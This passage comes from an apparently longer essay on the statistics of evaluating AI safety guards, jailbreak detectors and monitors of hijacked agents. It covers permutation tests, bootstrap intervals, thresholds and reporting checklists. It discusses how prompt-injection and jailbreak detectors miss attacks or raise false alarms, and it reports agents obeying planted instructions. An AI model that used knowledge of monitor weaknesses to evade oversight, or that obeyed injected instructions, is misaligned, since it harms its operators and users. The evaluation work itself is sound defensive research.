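4. Count the orders that score at least 0.81, including the true one. There are 11, so the p-value is 11/120, or 0.09.

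An AUROC of 0.81 on ten prompts is weak evidence, because roughly one random scorer in eleven would do as well as this detector. AP gives the same p-value, because 11 orders reach the detector's AP of 0.72. A larger test set has too many orders to list, so evaluators draw several thousand shuffles at random and count how many score at least as well as the detector. They then add one to both that count and the total number of shuffles, to include the true order.

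A classifier that always answers "unsafe" gets the same F1 in every shuffle of a permutation test, so its p-value is 1, even if that F1 is high. If the evaluator chose the detector's threshold on the test data, each shuffle has to include the same threshold search. Otherwise only the real result benefits from the search, and the p-value will tend to be too low.

Drawing random scores is equivalent to shuffling the labels, and Abbasi and colleagues include the result as a row in their table. They tested 2,000 random scorers on the 831 attacked and 825 harmless records from AgentDrift. At a 2% attack rate, the average AP was 0.022, and 95% of the random scorers fell between 0.019 and 0.027. The average is slightly above the attack rate of 0.020 because a lucky guess at the top of the ranking raises AP by more than an unlucky one lowers it. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had an AP of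 0.072, so its score is poor but not due to luck. At a 1% attack rate, the 95% range was 0.009 to 0.016, so a detector with an AP 1.5 times its baseline could still be scoring at random.

A small p-value doesn't show that a detector is useful. The interval for Llama-3.1-8B's LR+ on R-Judge excluded 1, yet the model flagged 96% of the benign records. A small p-value also doesn't rule out a shortcut, such as flagging long prompts. That rule can easily pass a permutation test, because shuffling breaks every link between score and label, including one due to prompt length.

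Shuffling the labels is also valid only if, under pure chance, any example could have carried any label. Wang and colleagues declined to compute such a p-value when they compared the safety scores of models from different developers, because they did not think the developers' names were interchangeable across models. The same problem arises when someone builds a test set from 30 templates and fills each with either ten harmful requests or ten harmless ones. In that case, the evaluator should shuffle the labels of whole templates rather than single prompts.

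### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap interval shows how much a result would vary if someone collected another test set of the same size and kind. For the running example's precision at 1% prevalence, the steps are:

1. Draw 300 prompts from the 300 harmful ones, putting each back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Draw 700 from the 700 harmless ones in the same way.
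2. Compute the metric on this new set. One draw might contain 233 caught prompts and 78 false alarms, for a TPR of 0.777, an FPR of 0.111 and a precision of 0.066.
3. Repeat 2,000 times.
4. Sort the 2,000 values and drop the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains runs from about 0.060 to 0.092.

The procedure treats the prompts as independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the 300 harmful prompts came from 30 jailbreak templates with ten requests each, and the guard catches every prompt from 24 templates and none from the other six. Recall is still 0.80, but the evaluator has observed only 30 independent outcomes. Resampling single prompts gives an interval of 0.75 to 0.84. Resampling whole templates gives roughly 0.65 to 0.93, which is a much better guide to how the guard will do on untried templates.

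The outcomes of prompts from the same template usually agree only partly. If each template has m prompts and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance of recall is 1 + (m−1)ρ times what it would be if the prompts were independent. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of only 0.1, the correct interval is 1.38 times as wide as one that assumes independence. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark that ranks language models on research ideas, measured the effect on 1,200 comparisons in groups of six that shared the same background literature. Resampling whole groups widened the intervals by 11% to 27%, and the ranking of the models stayed the same.

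There are two ways to resample groups, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) covers both for texts grouped by writer. In the cluster bootstrap, the evaluator draws people and keeps all their texts. In the hierarchical bootstrap, the evaluator also draws from each person's texts, which tends to give wider intervals. Repeated answers to one question also form a group, so the software library *evalci* (2026) resamples them together.

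Neither method can make up for having very few groups. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a paper on how language models learn to copy names, resampled templates first and then items, but it had only three or four templates. It therefore reports intervals from both kinds of resampling and relies on neither alone.

Abbasi and colleagues resampled AgentDojo's 2,686 records by user task, of which there are only 117. AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a projected precision of 0.320 at a 2% attack rate, with an interval from 0.203 to 0.591. Because the interval includes 0.5, we can't tell from these data whether most of its alerts would be false, despite the large number of records.

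None of these intervals account for variation between runs of the same model on the same record, because resampling examples doesn't measure it. Abbasi and colleagues repeated 500 calls to each version of AlignmentCheck and got the same verdict 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran each model once per benchmark and point out that their intervals don't cover reruns.

Tables with many detectors also need a correction for multiple comparisons. If 15 random scorers each independently have a 5% probability of appearing better than chance, the probability that at least one does is 54%. *evalci* corrects for this across every pair of models in a comparison, not only the pairs an author chooses to mention. Abbasi and colleagues apply the same kind of correction, and call a result borderline if it depends on the correction or on what they resampled.

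### When there are no false alarms

The bootstrap fails when a detector makes no errors. The word-frequency detector in the hijacked-agent study flagged none of the 825 harmless AgentDrift records. Every resampled set therefore has no false alarms either, and the bootstrap interval for the FPR runs from 0 to 0.

If the true FPR is f, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent examples is (1−f)ⁿ. With an f of 0.4% and 825 records, that chance is about 4%, so the data only just rule out an FPR of 0.4%. Abbasi and colleagues therefore report "0.000 (≤0.004)". The upper limit is approximately 3/n, which gives 0.36% here.

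An operator with a million harmless sessions could therefore get around 4,000 false alerts from a detector that raised none in testing. The true limit may be higher, because the calculation treats each record as independent, while AgentDrift's records share tasks and templates.

### Jailbreak detectors as hypothesis tests

*Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* (Punjabi, ICML 2026) applies permutation reasoning to the detector's threshold. A detector that blocks a prompt resembles a statistical test that rejects the hypothesis "this prompt is harmless". But the default thresholds of jailbreak detectors lack the guaranteed rate of false rejections that a statistical test has.

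Punjabi's guarantee assumes only that a harmless prompt and its paraphrases are exchangeable. If someone writes nine paraphrases of a harmless question and the detector ranks all ten versions by score, the original should be equally likely to take any of the ten places. Its rank then gives a p-value, which can't be lower than 1/10 with nine paraphrases. Blocking only prompts with small p-values keeps the false alarm rate within a chosen limit, for any detector and any amount of data, without looking inside the detector.

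Punjabi tested Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI's moderation service, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4 on 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and the difficult part of OR-Bench. At their default thresholds, the five classifiers flagged between 5% and 92% of the prompts' paraphrases. Setting a threshold for each prompt from its paraphrases brought the false positive rates to between 11% and 23%. But it also lowered detection rates on JailbreakBench, a set of jailbreak test cases, from 36–100% across the five classifiers to 42% for Llama Guard 4 and 10–14% for the others.

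Dividing those rates gives a rough LR+, which indicates how informative a flag is. For the four weaker detectors, LR+ is between 0.4 and 1.3, so after the adjustment they can't be distinguished from random scorers. For Llama Guard 4, it is between 1.8 and 3.8. The harmless prompts are hard negatives, so all of these values would probably be higher on ordinary traffic.

The audit also found that the p-values were far from evenly spread, with distances from a uniform distribution of 0.13 to 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Punjabi treats this as evidence against the detectors. It seems to me at least as much evidence against the assumption that originals and paraphrases are exchangeable, because if they were, the ranks would be evenly spread for any detector, good or bad, apart from ties.

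XSTest suggests one way for that to fail, because a paraphrase may lose exactly the word that made a harmless prompt look dangerous.

### Unreadable outputs and refusals

Some detectors return no usable verdict for part of the test set, and the evaluator's treatment of those cases can change the result more than the choice of metric. Suppose again that a fifth of the running example's outputs are unreadable, evenly across both classes. The classifier then has three kinds of result:

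| | Flagged | Not flagged | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 192 | 48 | 60 |
| Harmless | 56 | 504 | 140 |

An evaluator can do four things with the last column:

| Unreadable outputs | Recall | FPR | LR+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
| Counted as "safe" | 0.64 | 0.08 | 8.0 |
| Counted as "unsafe" | 0.84 | 0.28 | 3.0 |
| Counted as errors | 0.64 | 0.28 | 2.3 |

Medical researchers have the same problem with blurred scans. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends printing the three-column table and counting every unclear result as an error, a rule called "intention to diagnose". This is a useful worst case for guards, but no product behaves that way. Software that can't read a verdict either blocks the text or lets it through.

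In the R-Judge audit, Wang and colleagues required a readable verdict on at least 90% of records. That excluded Qwen3-32B, whose verdicts were unreadable on 21% of records, or about 120. In a later round, GPT-5 gave a valid verdict on only 20.1% of the 571 records. Any score for it would have described only about 115 records, which were probably not a random sample.

Their results on InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys planted instructions, show how much such choices can change a score. Llama-3.1-8B gave valid output on 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 31.9% of those. Counting invalid outputs as successful attacks lowers its score to 12.3%, and counting them as safe raises it to 73.7%. With invalid outputs counted as safe, it beats Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had only three invalid outputs and so scores about 71% under every method. More capable models also tended to give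 more valid outputs, so leaving out the invalid ones doesn't affect all models equally.

A refusal by the judging model is a special case. Claude Sonnet 5.5, running the AlignmentCheck prompt, refused 174 times on the AgentDojo records. The released software flags any step it can't read, so Abbasi and colleagues counted the refusals as flags. The FPR was 0.038 with them and 0.028 without. The higher figure is for the monitor as an operator would run it, and the lower one is for the model's own judgement. If recall stayed the same, using the lower FPR would raise the projected precision at a 2% attack rate from 0.32 to 0.39. With Llama 3.3 the team forced the output into the required format, and every call returned a valid verdict.

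### Thresholds chosen on the test data

A threshold chosen on the test data always meets its target FPR on that data. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026), which tests detectors that use a model's internal activations, compared such thresholds with one set in advance for a 1% FPR on 500 safe prompts. On prompts similar to those 500, the preset threshold gave an FPR of 1.2% and almost as much recall as a threshold chosen on the test set. On WildJailbreak, the harmless prompts scored lower, so the FPR fell to 0.2% and the detector caught only 3% of attacks. It would have caught 25% with a threshold chosen on WildJailbreak itself, so reporting that figure would overstate the recall an operator would get by a factor of eight.

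The FPR can also end up above its target. The MTK detector's FPR rose far above its 5% target on real users' prompts, and in the same tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, the FPR of a linear probe on Llama 2 rose to 19.8%. Recall can miss its target too. Abbasi and colleagues set their recurrent network's threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data, and it caught 68% of those in the test data.

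A results table should identify the data used to choose the threshold and give the number of examples in that data, along with the false positive rate at that threshold on the test set.

### How often the facts are missing

Abbasi and colleagues checked eleven evaluations of agent-record detectors, which used fixed attack shares ranging from 16% to 86%. A classifier that always answers "unsafe" would get an F1 of 0.28 at the lowest share and 0.93 at the highest, so F1 scores from two of these papers may not be comparable. Only four gave a result that doesn't depend on one threshold, such as an AUROC or a curve, and one gave no numbers.

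Six of the eleven had neither a test on a second benchmark nor a control trained on the target data, and the other five had only a partial version of one. Three did not test any change of conditions. One evaluated attackers who adapt to the detector.

This was not a systematic review. The team searched without a registered protocol and says it may have missed some papers. The review also covers only one part of the field, so the proportions may not hold for guards that read prompts. The missing baselines and FPRs in the guard papers discussed earlier suggest that reporting on those guards is not much better, but nobody seems to have counted how many papers omit these figures.

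### What medicine already requires

Medical researchers have had a checklist for reporting diagnostic accuracy, called STARD (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy), since 2003. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD reporting checklist* sets out the 30 items of the 2015 version. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) extends the checklist to AI with 18 new or modified items, which more than 240 people took part in agreeing on. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline, lists 14 of these as new and four as revisions.

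Abbasi and colleagues end their study with seven recommendations. The table shows most of them beside the two medical lists, with the number of each recommendation or item in brackets. The wording of the AI items comes from one study's completed checklist, *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

| What to report | Abbasi and colleagues | STARD 2015 | STARD-AI |
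|---|---|---|---|
| Results counted by true class | Rates only (2) | Yes (23) | Yes (30) |
| Intervals | Yes (1) | Yes (24) | Yes (31) |
| Origin of the threshold | Must not be test data (4) | Planned or exploratory (12a) | Planned or exploratory (15c) |
| Unclear results | No | Yes (15) | Yes (19) |
| Mix of negatives | Yes (2) | Yes (21b) | Yes (26b) |
| Prevalence in real use | Precision at several rates (1) | No separate item | Whether the data match it (28) |
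| Data from another source | With a control (6) | No separate item | How they differ (29) |
| Simple content baseline | Yes (5) | No | No |
| Stored outputs | No | No | Yes (40b) |

The other two recommendations are to state how many tools in the test set also appear in training (3) and to test released monitors by the same rules as trained detectors (7).

The lists complement each other. STARD requires the full cross tabulation, which Abbasi and colleagues don't mention, and *PRIDASE 2024 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies in endodontics* explains that these counts let a reader recalculate the prevalence and every measure of accuracy. STARD also covers unclear results. But neither medical list requires a trivial or simple baseline. Text classifiers need one more than blood tests do, because a text classifier can score well by recognising the template a text came from, and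 a blood test can hardly do anything similar. STARD also only requires authors to disclose how they set a threshold, so they could choose it on the test data, say so, and still comply.

Authors don't always report everything a checklist asks for. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 diagnostic studies that one radiology journal published in 2015 and 2019. All but one named a measure of accuracy in the title or abstract, but fewer than 20% reported the cross tabulation, the reason for the sample size, or what happened to unclear results. The completed STARD-AI checklist also has no page number beside sample size, error analysis or stored outputs. Still, evaluations cited in *PRISMA-DTA for Abstracts* found that reporting became more complete after STARD appeared, so a checklist for safety classifiers would probably help somewhat.

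### A results table for the running example

The table below reports the running example with three comparison rows. The random scorer flags 31% of the prompts, the same share as the guard. The simple baseline flags every prompt over 150 words, and for this table it catches half of the harmful prompts and flags a fifth of the harmless ones. AP is calculated from the labels alone because the guard gives no score.

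| | Flagged: harmful, harmless | TPR | FPR | LR+ | AP (baseline 0.30) | Precision at 10% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard | 240 of 300, 70 of 700 | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) | 8.0 (6.4–10.1) | 0.68 (0.64–0.72) | 0.47 (0.41–0.53) | 0.075 (0.060–0.092) |
| "Always unsafe" | 300 of 300, 700 of 700 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Random scorer | 93 of 300, 217 of 700 | 0.31 (0.27–0.35) | 0.31 (0.29–0.33) | 1.0 (0.8–1.2) | 0.30 (0.28–0.33) | 0.10 (0.08–0.12) | 0.010 (0.008–0.012) |
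| Over 150 words | 150 of 300, 140 of 700 | 0.50 (0.44–0.56) | 0.20 (0.17–0.23) | 2.5 (2.1–3.0) | 0.41 (0.38–0.44) | 0.22 (0.19–0.25) | 0.025 (0.021–0.030) |

The brackets show 95% intervals, calculated as if the prompts were independent. In the random scorer's row, they show how much results vary between random scorers. The AP in that row is calculated from the random scores before any threshold is applied.

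Each column exposes a different fault:

- The counts expose a test set with only one class, or with too few harmless prompts to measure an FPR.
- TPR exposes a guard that rarely flags anything, and so looks precise while missing most harm.
- FPR exposes a guard that owes its recall to flagging nearly everything.
- LR+ exposes a guard whose flags carry no information, whatever its F1.
- AP beside its baseline exposes a score that is high only because most of the test set is harmful.
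- Precision at stated prevalences exposes a guard whose alerts would be mostly false in real use, as this one's would be at 1%.

Readers can use the intervals to check whether a result could be luck, and the last row to check whether a shortcut could explain it. Here the guard's LR+ is well above the length rule's, so length alone can't explain the guard's result. If the length rule had matched the guard's 240 and 70, readers could not have learned this from any other row.

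A note under the table should give the source of the threshold, the number of unreadable outputs and how the evaluator counted them. If the harmless prompts include hard negatives, the table should report the guard's FPR separately for those and for the other harmless prompts. This makes the table larger than in most guard papers, but it replaces a column of F1 scores, which readers can't interpret without other figures.

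### Releasing the scores

Even this table fixes choices that a reader may want to change. With a file that has one line per example, a reader can move the threshold, recalculate AP for another prevalence, remove duplicates, correct labels, or resample by template instead of by prompt. Each line needs an identifier, the true label, the source dataset, the template or task, and the detector's score and raw output.

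Some comparisons require per-prompt results, because the same two recalls can come from different patterns of misses. Suppose a second guard catches 231 of the 300 harmful prompts, nine fewer than the first. If it misses everything the first guard misses and nine more, the first guard catches all nine prompts on which they differ. Two equally good guards would produce a result this lopsided only 0.4% of the time. If the two guards' misses are unrelated, the first catches about 55 prompts that the second misses, and the second catches about 46 that the first misses, a difference that could easily be luck.

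Raw outputs also help people find mistakes. In an earlier version of the hijacked-agent study, the software matched some tool calls with the output of a different step. Correcting this changed the content of 413 of the 2,686 AgentDojo records. Abbasi and colleagues have published every call to the monitor with its output and score. Wang and colleagues' published logs let a reader repeat their analysis without paying for model calls.

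Some developers can't publish the texts because they contain private messages or working attacks. These developers can still publish the labels, groups and scores under anonymous identifiers. Readers can then do every calculation in the table except the one for the length rule, which also needs a column of word counts.
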